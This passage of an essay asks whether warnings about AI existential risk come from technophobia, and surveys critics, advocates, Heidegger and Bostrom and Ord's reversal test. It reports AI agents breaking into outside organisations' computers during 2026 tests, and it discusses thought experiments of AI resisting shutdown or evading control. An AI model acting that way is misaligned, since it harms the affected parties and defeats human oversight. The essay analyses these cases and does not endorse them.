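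The paper concludes that nobody can rule out a significant risk without being unreasonably confident in these stories. But people tend to say 50 per cent when they have no idea, and multiplying four such guesses doesn't produce a reliable estimate. The method also requires sceptics to explain how humanity will survive, when they may reasonably reply that whoever predicts its destruction should make their case first.

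Neither premise mentions fear, and evidence can count for or against both. Researchers can measure whether AI systems are still improving. They can also test whether a system resists shutdown when it would gain by doing so. If fear distorts the argument, it probably does so when people judge what the results imply for much more powerful systems that nobody has built yet.

### The Luddite Award

In December 2015 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, published ten nominees for its annual Luddite Award. The list included "alarmists" about an AI apocalypse, campaigners against autonomous weapons, and opponents of genetically modified food (ITIF 2015). It also included the paper industry, for opposing electronic labels, and several states, for banning red-light cameras. The paper industry's opposition didn't come from fear of the labels, and ITIF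 admitted that some of the interests it was attacking were economic. In practice, then, it used "neo-Luddite" for anyone who gets in the way of innovation.

The AI alarmists won the public vote with 27 per cent. Announcing the result, ITIF's president, Robert Atkinson, said that Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking were of course not Luddites personally, and called them pioneers of science and technology. He found it hard to think of anyone who had invested as much in AI research as Musk. But he complained that they had encouraged a neo-Luddite mood and that their "doomsday scenarios" would frighten policymakers into supporting less research.

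With this concession, Atkinson gave up the claim that fear of technology had caused the warnings and kept only a claim about their effect. But a true warning can have a bad effect. If a doctor says that a popular drug damages the liver, its maker may lose money that it would have spent on better drugs, but that loss doesn't make the doctor wrong. Atkinson could still argue that the warnings are false, or that scientists should keep quiet about unlikely dangers, but calling someone a Luddite supports neither argument.

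Russell and Tegmark (2015), in *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites*, replied to the list of nominees before the vote closed. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, co-wrote a standard textbook on AI, and Max Tegmark, a physicist, is president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI. They pointed out that Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener had both expected trouble from superhuman machines. If those two, Bill Gates and Musk were Luddites, they wrote, "then the word has lost its meaning". Their reply refutes the label, but pioneers can still be wrong about risks, and Musk's success with rockets is not evidence about AI.

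They also disputed the alleged effect, since investment in AI had reached a record during the two years in which the warnings spread. They added that researchers wanted to keep AI beneficial and did not want to slow research down. That part of the reply is now out of date, because in 2023 the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Wanting to pause one kind of AI is very different from opposing technology in general, but ITIF could fairly say that it had foreseen a demand for delay.

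### Anxiety that comes from confusion

In *AI Anxiety*, Johnson and Verdicchio use the title phrase for a fear that results from mistaken beliefs. Calling someone technophobic implies the reverse, that her fear produced the beliefs. If Johnson and Verdicchio are right, someone who is anxious about AI needs better information, and nobody has to examine her temperament.

They find three confusions. The first, which they call "sociotechnical blindness", is looking only at programs and forgetting the people who build, run and repair them. A trading program does nothing without a stock exchange, and it would be absurd to imagine trading programs carrying on after everyone had lost interest in money. Brown and Duguid had made much the same complaint about Joy.

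The second confusion is about autonomy. Engineers call a vacuum cleaner autonomous because it steers itself around a flat, and the public then imagines something with a will of its own. Johnson and Verdicchio cite a thought experiment by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, in which a robot whose only goal is to win at chess kills the person trying to unplug it and robs banks to pay for chess books. They ask who armed the robot, and they object that "drive" and "goal" don't mean the same in a robot as in a human being.

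Omohundro can accept the point about words. A chess program protects its king without caring about it, and we can still predict that it will move the king out of check. His argument assumes only that a system reliably picks actions that lead to its goal. The objection about the knife is better, because a machine can't stab anyone without an arm and the software to control it. But that objection applies less to a program with internet access, which can do a lot of damage without an arm.

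According to Johnson and Verdicchio, people also imagine the end result of a long development while ignoring the decisions that people will make on the way. They conclude that no future follows from the nature of computation alone. This is true, but it doesn't contradict the two-premise argument, which predicts that people competing with one another will make bad decisions.

Johnson and Verdicchio write that "fear and trepidation are justified", because people will decide what kind of AI we get, and those people may be negligent or may serve their own interests. They also accept that AI can get out of human control, and that switching it off will do more harm as we come to depend on it. They therefore agree with the people they criticise about a lot, and differ mainly over whether to blame the machine or its makers.

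### What do the sceptics argue?

In *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy listed terms that sceptics had applied to people who warn about AI, including "technophobic", "luddite", "paranoid", "technopanic", "neo-fear" and "Frankenstein complex". He also included "sociotechnical blindness", although Johnson and Verdicchio had given arguments for using that term. The list shows that the charge was common by 2021, but it mixes diagnoses with insults.

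Yampolskiy explains his opponents' views in much the same way. He attributes scepticism to financial interest, optimism bias and ignorance of the literature, and suggests that some people reject the idea of superintelligence because it threatens their self-worth. He also writes of "denialism" and compares it to climate change denial. But later in the paper he answers the sceptics' objections one by one and concedes that "skepticism" is a fair word for doubts about future systems, since nobody can test those systems yet.

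In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstructed the three arguments they judged most common in the media. None of the three has a premise about fear. Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute.

The first argument is that talk of extinction distracts from present harms such as biased software and misinformation. One version adds that such talk feeds hype and investment and lets technology executives dominate the debate about regulation. Swoboda and colleagues found little evidence for this. In California, the governor signed several laws on current problems such as deepfakes while vetoing a bill about catastrophic risks. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold in a single year, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains that better than warnings do. The rise also counts against ITIF's prediction that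 warnings would deprive AI of funding, though nobody knows how much investors would have spent without them. Warnings can't both reduce investment overall, as ITIF predicted, and increase it, as this version of the distraction argument claims.

According to the second argument, AI becomes an existential danger only through human frailty, such as carelessness or malice. Since we already have good reason to reduce frailty, the argument goes, we needn't devote many resources to scenarios in which AI takes over. Swoboda and colleagues reply that separate groups of researchers could together create a danger even if none of them was careless. A defender can call that frailty too, but then every accident with any technology is due to frailty, and we can no longer use the argument to decide what to do.

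The third argument is that humanity will have many chances to stop a dangerous AI. Steven Pinker's advice about a malevolent, tamper-proof computer was "don't build one". Others have said that an AI would need people to supply its electricity and chips, or that we could always switch it off. Swoboda and colleagues answer that a superintelligence is by definition far better than we are at planning and persuasion, so it would probably evade later attempts to stop it. This reply applies only to a machine that already has those abilities, and gives no reason to think people would fail to stop a weaker one first.

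Swoboda and colleagues were looking for arguments, so they would have left out accusations of technophobia that were mere insults. Their selection therefore doesn't show that the accusation is rare, but it does suggest that the sceptics' main case doesn't depend on it.

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. They criticise bold claims with little support and the habit of describing machines as if they were people. One paper in their sample predicts that AI will develop motives when it becomes aware of its "own mortality". They also borrow the phrase "wishful worries" for problems that it would be nice to have. On this view, someone who warns about superintelligence may be too impressed by technology, which is closer to technophilia than to technophobia. Sceptics accuse the same people of both.

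### Officials, investors and executives since 2025

In a lecture in September 2025, the American investor Peter Thiel said that the Antichrist of the twenty-first century would be "a Luddite who wants to stop all science". SpaceDaily reports from leaked recordings that he named as examples the climate activist Greta Thunberg and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI. According to Gizmodo, Thiel had once funded Yudkowsky, and he thought the Antichrist of the seventeenth or eighteenth century would have been an evil scientist like Dr. Strangelove. *Peter Thiel brings his Antichrist lectures to Rome* (Bove, 2026) reports that Italian politicians called his ideas "scandalous" when he repeated the lectures there in March 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that he had co-written two essays on the theme by July.

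Thiel's "Luddite" is mainly someone who exploits fear. He told the columnist Ross Douthat in June 2025, in an interview quoted by The Advocate, that the demand to stop science "has political resonance". He worries that people will accept a world government in return for safety. Someone could share that worry and also believe that advanced AI is very dangerous. The phrase "all science" is inaccurate for Yudkowsky, who wants to halt the development of superhuman AI. Thiel's theory is itself an apocalyptic warning, and anyone who judges warnings by motive could judge his the same way. In the same recordings he complains that financial regulation has made it "quite difficult to hide one's money".

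Bareis and colleagues name Thiel among the people who have helped move existential risk from AI to the centre of American policymaking. In his lectures, however, he treats people who keep warning of that risk as the danger.

American officials have used milder language. In Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety". He was accusing his opponents of excessive anxiety, which is close to calling them technophobic. That October, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, accused the AI company Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it was frightening people to get rules that would hurt smaller competitors. This accusation implies calculation rather than the sincere fear implied by Vance's complaint. A company could be guilty of both, but each would need separate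 evidence.

Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, complained in January 2026 that so much talk of doom was scaring people away from investments that would make AI safer. ITIF makes the same claim about the effects of such warnings. Huang has a financial interest in AI investment because Nvidia sells the chips.

### Agents that acted without permission

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that some of their AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) had broken into outside organisations' computers without authorisation during tests. Both companies then suspended some of their work.

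These incidents support part of the second premise. AI systems pursued a task by harmful means that their makers hadn't intended and failed to prevent, which is a loss of control on a small scale. The incidents also weaken Johnson and Verdicchio's question about the knife, because the agents needed only a network connection. But people had set up the tests and the faulty safeguards, which fits Johnson and Verdicchio's advice to watch the humans.

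The incidents make it harder to dismiss every worry about losing control of AI as a fear that people picked up from films, but they are not evidence that AI will cause human extinction. The agents broke into computers, and people then contained them and changed the safeguards. A system that threatened humanity would have to keep people from stopping it, probably for a long time, and have the means to do far greater harm. More capable systems might manage that, or better safeguards might come first, and a few break-ins aren't enough to predict which.

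## Do the people who give these warnings fear technology in general?

Someone who fears technology in general should object to many unrelated technologies. Eliezer Yudkowsky is a good first test case because hardly anyone predicts anything worse. In 2025 he and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about superintelligent AI whose title they mean literally.

In *Are you anti-technology?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares say they are not. They say they publicly support nuclear energy, cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them), raising human intelligence, and medical trials that deliberately infect volunteers. They also approve of London's burning coal to industrialise, although the smoke gave many people lung cancer, because they think the world was better off afterwards.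 They think customers who understand a technology's dangers may gamble with their own lives, but they treat AI differently because the builders of a superintelligence would be gambling with everyone's.

People accused of technophobia have an obvious reason to write such a list, so Yudkowsky's earlier writing is better evidence. Yudkowsky (2008) described his upbringing in *Raised in Technophilia*. His father used to say that if the present system had existed a century earlier, it would have outlawed cars to protect the saddle industry. At nine he read a book by the science-fiction writer Jerry Pournelle that answered predictions of famine and exhausted resources. He came to see history as a fight between the engineers who had raised living standards and the people who had resisted smallpox vaccination, anaesthetics in childbirth and steam engines. In 2008 he still thought this picture largely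 right. He cited an estimate that slow drug approval in America prevents 5,000 casualties a year and causes at least 20,000.

Yudkowsky's first doubts came in 1997 or 1998, in an argument about nanotechnology. Other enthusiasts claimed that defence against hostile molecular machines would be easy, and some talked about unassailable walls of diamond. He pointed out that diamond doesn't stop a nuclear weapon. By the end of the argument he had noticed for the first time that the survival of intelligent life was at stake. He concluded that he had been too attached to the benefits he expected and must have flinched from the thought of extinction.

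He carried on with his plan to develop AI at full speed, but his reason was now that it should arrive before nanotechnology. Enthusiasm, not fear, led him to keep the same conclusion when his reason changed. He recognised the mistake only later.

Yudkowsky was already worried about AI when he wrote this account, so he may have remembered events as neater than they were. But documents from the time support it. In 1996, aged about seventeen, he published an essay looking forward eagerly to superhuman intelligence, and in 2000 he helped found an institute to build it. The documents also show that he forecast poorly. In about 1999 he gave humanity at most a 30 per cent chance of survival and expected a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015. He raised that false alarm because he overestimated how fast technology would advance, a mistake that enthusiasts make at least as easily as technophobes.

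Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, a hostile critique of Yudkowsky and Soares, complains that the two men do not object to superintelligence in itself. If that is right, they want to build it later and more safely, which a technophobe would be unlikely to want.

### What the others welcome and oppose

Nick Bostrom has been accused of alarmism about AI, and has accused critics of genetic enhancement of the same thing. In *Human Genetic Enhancements* (2003), he argued that anyone who wants to ban genetic enhancement bears a heavy burden of proof. Critics had predicted that parents who chose their children's genes would love them less. He called this "alarmist" and pointed out that parents love children conceived by IVF. In the same article, he warned that future technologies could make intelligent life extinct. Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* (2026)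 describes the stance of his book *Superintelligence* (2014) as notably precautionary.

A Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares lists Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* among books on catastrophic AI. But Russell, who has spent his career in the field, also argues in the book that AI could give everyone on Earth a good standard of living if its designers make it defer to people. Ian Hacking thought the dire warnings against enhancement supported great caution, but he was grateful for his own artificial corneas.

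Habermas defended technology against Herbert Marcuse, another philosopher of the left, who had hoped for a new kind of technology that would treat nature as a partner. In a 1968 essay, *Technology and Science as "Ideology"*, Habermas replied that technology is a project of the whole human species and that nothing more humane is available to replace it. Leon Kass, a doctor and biochemist by training, has opposed cloning and attempts to extend life far beyond its present span, but in a 2005 newspaper article, *A Way Forward on Stem Cells*, he supported research into obtaining stem cells without destroying embryos.

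Two American campaigners come closer to opposing technology in general. In *Enough* (2003), Bill McKibben wanted to stop heritable gene editing, advanced robotics and much of nanotechnology, though he accepted gene therapy for patients. In *Here Comes the Sun* (2025), he celebrates cheap solar power. Jeremy Rifkin went to court in the 1980s to stop scientists releasing engineered bacteria meant to protect crops from frost, and he has fought genetically modified food ever since. But he championed hydrogen, renewable energy and digital networks in *The Hydrogen Economy* (2002) and *The Third Industrial Revolution* (2011).

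| Author | Has welcomed | Has opposed or warned against | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Nuclear energy, cryonics, raising human intelligence | Superintelligent AI | If Anyone Builds It |
| Bostrom | Genetic enhancement | Rushing to superintelligence | Bostrom; Mindplex |
| Russell | AI that defers to people | AI with fixed goals, autonomous weapons | *Human Compatible* |
| Hacking | His artificial corneas | Enhancement without great caution | *The Abolition of Man* (2009) |
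| Habermas | Industrial technology, gene editing against extreme harms | Designing children | The 1968 essay; *The Future of Human Nature* |
| Kass | Stem cells from sources other than embryos | Human cloning | *A Way Forward on Stem Cells*; *The Wisdom of Repugnance* |
| McKibben | Solar power, gene therapy for patients | Heritable gene editing, advanced robotics | *Here Comes the Sun*; *Enough* |
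| Rifkin | Hydrogen, renewable energy, digital networks | Genetically modified organisms | *The Hydrogen Economy*; his lawsuits |

Nobody in the table opposes all technology, but this is weak evidence because almost everyone likes some technology. Support for a technology that alarms other people is stronger evidence that an author doesn't fear technology in general. Yudkowsky and Bostrom have the strongest records here, since the technologies they support include nuclear reactors and edited embryos, which frighten many people. McKibben and Rifkin mostly welcome technologies that are widely seen as gentle, so their records are weaker evidence. Someone could prefer solar panels to engineered bacteria because of an ecological principle, or because they dread anything that seems unnatural.

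### Heidegger

The German philosopher Martin Heidegger is the hardest case because he wrote about modern technology as a whole. In *The Question Concerning Technology* (1954), he argued that it is essentially a way of seeing, which he called *Gestell*, or "enframing". People who see this way treat everything as stock to use when they need it. They see the Rhine as a supplier of water power, and eventually they see people as stock too. Heidegger thought this way of seeing was the greatest danger because it could drive out every other way of understanding the world. In a 1966 interview, he said that photographs of the earth from the moon had frightened him and that the uprooting of humanity no longer required an atom bomb.

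Sylla (2015), in *Tecnofobia vs. Tecnofilia*, accepts that Heidegger's philosophy can be called technophobic "with some justification", and describes how Sloterdijk turned against it. He also gives a sympathetic reader's reply that Heidegger thought humanity's rescue depended on understanding the essence of technology, which someone who simply hated machines would be unlikely to say. Sylla finds this only partly convincing, because Heidegger insisted that the essence of technology is nothing technical. The rescue he had in mind therefore seems closer to replacing technology with art, or with a calm acceptance of things, than to improving it.

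Heidegger rejected the charge in a 1955 speech, saying that it would be foolish to attack technology blindly and recommending that people use devices while remaining able to put them down. Thomson (2025), in *Heidegger on Technology's Danger and Promise in the Age of AI*, draws on Heidegger's distinction between fear and anxiety. Fear has an object, such as an approaching bear, while anxiety comes from no longer feeling at home in the world and has no object of its own, though it can attach itself to many. Thomson asks whether anxiety about technology might reveal something, and wants people to resist, at least briefly, the demand to act at once.

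The weakness of this defence is that an anxiety that can attach to almost anything is close to what critics mean by technophobia, and it doesn't help anyone judge whether a dam is more dangerous than an engineered mosquito. Still, a calm reader who accepted Heidegger's theory would also be suspicious of modern technology in general, so Heidegger's own suspicion doesn't settle whether the fear or the theory came first. Critics can attack the theory directly by asking whether engineers see rivers and people as nothing but stock.

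### Expecting disaster and going ahead

Some people are pessimistic about technology and still want more of it. Verdoux (2009), in *Transhumanism, Progress and the Future*, rejected the idea that history is a record of improvement. He counted 23 categories of existential risk in a list by Bostrom, compared with one or two before 1945, and nearly all the new ones come from technology. He thought technical solutions often only undo the harm technology has done. For example, if engineers built microscopic robots to stop other microscopic robots from devouring the planet, we would be about as safe as we are now, when neither kind exists.

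Verdoux's figures are weaker than his example. Anyone can lengthen a list of categories by dividing them more finely, and he granted that more categories need not mean a higher probability. He also saw a rising trend in experts' estimates, which included a 30 per cent chance of extinction within 500 years and a 50 per cent chance that intelligent life won't last the century. But if the risk is constant, 30 per cent over 500 years is only about 7 per cent a century. The experts disagreed, so their estimates don't show that the danger had grown.

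Verdoux nevertheless held that we ought to pursue human enhancement, so even if he feared technology, he didn't base his recommendation on that fear. He thought enhancement would increase the chance that we destroy ourselves, but that the alternatives, such as giving up dangerous technologies or going back to hunting and gathering, were even less safe. He called his position "rational capitulationism".

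Bostrom now takes a similar view of AI. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 445*, quotes Bostrom's reply to Yudkowsky and Soares that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". For example, a woman might expect to live forty more years without superintelligence and a thousand more with it. If she counts only expected years of life, she gains from developing it as long as the chance of catastrophe is below 96 per cent, because 4 per cent of 1,000 is 40.

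Bostrom's models are more elaborate, but they also often favour accepting a high risk. They cover only people who already exist. In a note to the version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* he posted online, he explains that he set aside the aim of minimising existential risk and that other factors would matter to an overall judgement. Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, calls racing towards superintelligence "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Both take the danger of extinction seriously but disagree about whether to accept it.

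### Warnings from the builders

People who have built a technology are less likely than most to fear technology in general. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten other scientists published a letter in *Science* about recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genes from different organisms. They asked colleagues to put off certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics. The signatories included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had worked out the year before how to copy foreign genes in bacteria. Berg had already postponed his own experiment to put DNA from a monkey tumour virus into a common gut bacterium.

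About 140 people met at Asilomar, in California, in February 1975 and agreed that most of the work could resume under safety measures that matched the risk. The American authorities relaxed their rules as evidence grew that the experiments were safer than many had feared. James Watson, who had signed the letter, later came to think the alarm was a mistake. The scientists' fear, if that is the right word, was about particular experiments and faded when the evidence changed.

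In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning in the same journal about mirror life. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, but life uses only one of the two. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. The scientists feared that immune systems and the viruses that infect bacteria would fail to recognise it, so it could spread through people, animals and plants. Some of them, including the chemist Kate Adamala, had been working towards such a cell but stopped. The group asked others not to create one unless strong evidence showed it would be safe, but wanted research on mirror-image drugs to continue.

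Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work that underlies modern AI. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers. He had thought that machines cleverer than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but the performance of new language models changed his mind. Bengio began to warn of the dangers that same year, and has said he had looked away from them partly because he wanted to feel good about his work. LeCun still dismisses the fear of extinction. Expertise alone therefore doesn't settle whether that fear is justified, but a dislike of computers is an implausible explanation for any of their views.

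The largest warning of this kind came on 28 July 2026, when staff of AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories that day, all at companies building the most advanced models. They included Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, gave a higher total the next day. The signatories asked the American government to support international work on tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026).

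In their open letter, employees of frontier AI labs asked for the means to slow down if that became necessary, not for an immediate halt. Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces the opening, where they say that AI could help create "a dramatically better future", and reports that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had broken into other firms' systems. Its head, Sam Altman, had been a leading advocate of speed, but according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), he called this the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". He later said that society might need time to prepare for what AI can now do. Altman's feeling followed a real event, which makes it more informative than a lifelong dread would be.

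### What the records can't exclude

Fear is often selective. Many people who are terrified of flying drive to work calmly, although driving is more dangerous. Someone who dreads being outclassed might fear AI but not reactors or vaccines. Yudkowsky's support for nuclear energy is therefore good evidence against a general fear of technology, but little evidence against a specific fear of superior minds.

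Expertise doesn't rule out fear either. A virologist who has spent years working in protective suits may overestimate the danger of a virus escaping because she pictures it every day. Researchers may also believe their field is more powerful than it is, and so overestimate both its promise and its dangers.

Some critics may also be disappointed enthusiasts. Someone who once expected technology to save the world may turn against it zealously, or warn others out of guilt. Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2023 that a part of him regretted his life's work. Regret could make him exaggerate the dangers, but he may just as easily regret the work because he has judged them correctly.

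### Faith, hype, status and projection

People who concede that a warning doesn't come from technophobia often suggest another motive, and religion is a popular one. Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* opens with the interviewer saying he is amazed that clever people believe preposterous things. His examples are Yudkowsky and a geneticist who believes that Jesus rose from the dead.

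The religion scholar Robert Geraci made a more careful comparison in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010). He found patterns from Jewish and Christian apocalypses, such as the hope of a perfected world, in writers like Moravec and Kurzweil, who mostly welcome the machines. If this resemblance is a reason to doubt predictions of doom, it is at least as much a reason to doubt predictions of salvation. James Hughes, who had called opponents of enhancement "bioLuddites", applied the idea to both sides in a 2008 essay, warning that millennial thinking can make people too hopeful, too fatalistic or too ready for extreme action.

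The anthropologist Beth Singler has studied a stranger example, Roko's basilisk. In 2010 a member of LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky founded, wrote a post imagining a future AI that would punish people who had known it might exist and had not helped to build it. Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned discussion of it for years. Singler compared the idea to Pascal's wager, the argument that we should believe in God because the possible reward and punishment are infinite. The episode shows that some people on the forum thought about AI much as others have thought about hell. It is little evidence for or against the argument that a capable system would resist being switched off, which doesn't involve punishment.

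Amodei, who has warned about AI himself, criticised "doomerism" in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, meaning both the belief that doom is inevitable and a quasi-religious way of thinking about risk. He complained that in 2023 and 2024 some of the least sensible people became the most prominent and demanded extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. A warning can resemble a prophecy and still be right, as warnings about nuclear war show. Critics can look for more worrying signs, such as believers who keep moving the date of the end or treat doubt as a moral failing.

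Other critics suspect that the warnings are marketing. The historian Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that repeats an industry's boasts about its own products. A company that calls its model dangerously powerful is also advertising the model's power, which may attract investors. This explanation is most plausible when the warning requires no sacrifice from the company. It is less plausible for OpenAI, which paused the training of its own models after the breach, according to Axios. "Pacing the Frontier" is harder to judge, because a limit on every company would hurt the leading ones less than stopping alone and might protect them from newcomers. A wish to sell AI cannot explain Yudkowsky's warnings, since he wants nobody to build it.

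There is little evidence about whether status is a motive. Predicting the end of the world brings some people interviews and book sales but brings others ridicule, and it is hard to tell which they expected. A Truthdig article reports that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, does not contribute to its employees' retirement savings, and treats this as a sign of how seriously the two men take their prediction. The policy suggests they are sincere, but it also saves the institute money, so it isn't conclusive. Sincerity would make deliberate hype less likely, but it would not rule out fear of technology.

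Steven Pinker suggested in 2015 that people who imagine AI taking over are projecting the psychology of a dominant male onto intelligence. The writer Ted Chiang proposed in 2017 that technology executives imagine a machine that pursues one goal at any cost because their own companies behave that way. Projection may well explain why films give robots a desire for power, but the argument that a machine might resist being switched off doesn't depend on that desire. Chiang's suggestion could also support a warning, since a company that pursues growth at any cost might build a machine with the same fault.

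### The motives of people who dismiss warnings

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work with AI. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), which they first published on the company's website, replies to critics who say that Mechanize's work will destroy the world. If Yudkowsky is right, the three should close their business, so they have an obvious reason to find him wrong, and that is a reason to check their claims carefully. Anyone can check the claim in the title, that the stories are unfalsifiable, by asking Yudkowsky and Soares what evidence would change their minds.

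The test for a general fear of technology can also be used to look for a general liking for it. The technologies that ITIF defended with its Luddite Award, from electronic labels to AI, have little in common except that they are technologies. ITIF's record therefore favours technology more uniformly than any record in the table opposes it. This might be because technology companies help fund ITIF, but it might also reflect a sincere belief that innovation nearly always makes people better off. That belief would still have to allow for harmful innovations such as leaded petrol.

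Technophilia is hard to notice in oneself. Yudkowsky prided himself on finding flaws in other people's arguments, yet by his own account he managed never to see the possibility of human extinction, so he never got as far as rejecting it. To check whether someone has dismissed a warning out of technophilia, a reader could ask which technologies that person has ever thought too dangerous to build.

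## Can an argument be tested for attachment to the way things are?

Someone may oppose a new technology without fearing it, because she prefers things as they are. Status quo bias is a preference for the present state of affairs only because it is the present one. In *The Reversal Test* (2006), the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord argue that this bias may explain much of the opposition to enhancing human beings, and they propose two ways of detecting it.

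### Mugs, chocolate and power cuts

In one experiment, students filled in a short questionnaire. The experimenters rewarded one group with decorated mugs and the other with large bars of Swiss chocolate, then let everyone swap by holding up a card marked "Trade". About 90 per cent kept what they had. The experimenters had assigned the gifts at random, so roughly half the students should have preferred the gift they didn't get.

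The economist Jack Knetsch also ran a version with a third group, who chose between a mug and a candy bar. *legal theory*, a Harvard web page on law and economics, gives his results. In the third group, 56 per cent took the mug. Of the students who started with a mug, 89 per cent refused to trade it for a candy bar, but only 10 per cent of those who started with a candy bar would trade it for a mug.

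This doesn't prove that anybody was irrational. Bostrom and Ord concede that the students may have grown fond of their gifts, and it isn't unreasonable to keep something you're fond of. *Asymmetries in Exchange Behavior Incorrectly Interpreted as Evidence of Prospect Theory* (Plott and Zeiler, 2005) disputes the usual explanation, that people feel a loss more keenly than an equal gain. A student might instead keep her gift because she assumes the one she was handed is better. In experiments Plott and Zeiler published two years later, the effect disappeared when they changed the procedure.

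Fondness is a less likely explanation for the results of a survey of Californian electricity customers, who chose among six combinations of price and reliability. Of those with a reliable supply, 60.2 per cent preferred the service they had, and 5.7 per cent preferred the cheaper, less reliable service that other customers were getting. Of those with the less reliable supply, 58.3 per cent preferred to keep it, and 5.8 per cent preferred the reliable one. Few people are fond of power cuts, though some of these households may already have adapted to them, for instance by buying a generator.

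Opinions about reproduction can also change once a technology becomes part of ordinary life. In his slides *Genetic Interventions*, Bostrom compares two American polls. In 1969, 18 per cent of people said they would use IVF if they were infertile. In 1978, after the birth of Louise Brown, 53 per cent said so. But the news that she was healthy was evidence about IVF's safety, so we can't attribute all of the earlier reluctance to bias.

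### More, less or exactly as now

The reversal test has four steps:

1. Someone judges that changing a certain quantity, such as average intelligence, would have bad consequences overall.
2. Ask her about changing the same quantity in the opposite direction.
3. If she thinks that this would be bad overall too, it is up to her to explain why no change in the quantity would be an improvement.
4. If she can't, we have reason to suspect her of status quo bias.

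The test depends on the idea of a local optimum, a value that is better than the values just above and just below it. Imagine being set down at a random spot in hilly country. Summits take up very little of the land, so a step in one direction or the other will nearly always take you higher. Similarly, a quantity that could have had many values probably isn't at one of its few local optima, so anyone who says that it is should give a reason.

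Bostrom and Ord's main example is a safe, affordable genetic treatment that makes people more intelligent. Suppose it raised a population's average IQ by ten points. IQ scores have an average of 100 and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15. If the spread stayed the same, moving the average would greatly change the number of people at the extremes:

| Average IQ, on today's scale | Share above 130 | Share below 70 |
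|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0.4% | 9.1% |
| 100 (now) | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 110 | 9.1% | 0.4% |

A critic might say that an average IQ of 110 would be worse than 100 because cleverer people would get bored sooner, compete harder and invent deadlier weapons. She might also say that an average of 90 would be worse, because there would be fewer good doctors and engineers. But if gaining ten points would do more harm through weapons than good through medicine, we might expect losing ten points to prevent more deaths than it caused. She has to explain why the balance of harm and benefit changes at about 100.

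It would also be odd if today's average intelligence happened to be the best one. In the 1980s James Flynn showed that IQ scores in many countries had been rising by about three points a decade, or ten points in a little over thirty years. Psychologists disagree about how much of this was a real gain in intelligence. A critic who thinks the gain was real and that today's average is best has to explain why earlier increases were good but further ones would not be.

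The test also exposes a weakness in an argument by Kean Birch, whom Bostrom and Ord quote as an opponent of enhancement. Birch had argued that if all parents chose intelligence for their children, the benefit would cancel out, because no child would get ahead of the others. By the same reasoning, taking ten IQ points from every child would do no harm, because none would fall behind. But patients would suffer if all surgeons became less competent at once. Birch responded to the test in *Neoliberalising Bioethics* (2008), where he describes opponents of enhancement as arguing that new technologies won't solve problems such as inequality. They could be right about that even if the benefits of intelligence don't cancel out.

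### Four ways to pass

Bostrom and Ord discuss four answers that a critic could give, and argue that none of them works for intelligence.

Evolution may have brought a trait to its best value. If human hearts were too large or too small for our bodies, natural selection would probably have corrected them. But conditions have changed since our intelligence evolved. Our ancestors had no use for reading or long division, and a larger brain needed food that they often lacked. Before doctors could perform caesareans, babies with bigger heads were more likely to die at birth. Evolution may also never have produced some useful combinations of genes, and it favours traits that leave the most descendants, which may not be the traits that make people happy.

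A critic can also appeal to transition costs. Hardly anyone doubts that the metric system is better than American units, but switching might cost the United States more than it would gain. Enhanced children might need new school curricula, and parents might struggle to keep up with them. Bostrom and Ord reply that a society bears such costs once and keeps the benefits permanently. They admit that nobody can add up all the costs and benefits exactly, so people have to rely on intuition, which may be biased.

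Someone else may object that the change is too risky. Bostrom and Ord reply that she should count the possible good surprises as well as the bad ones. They imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, our ape-like ancestors, debating whether to become as intelligent as modern humans. The tribe could not have foreseen poetry, science or most of the other benefits. Greater intelligence might also help people prevent pandemics and other disasters, so refusing it carries a risk too.

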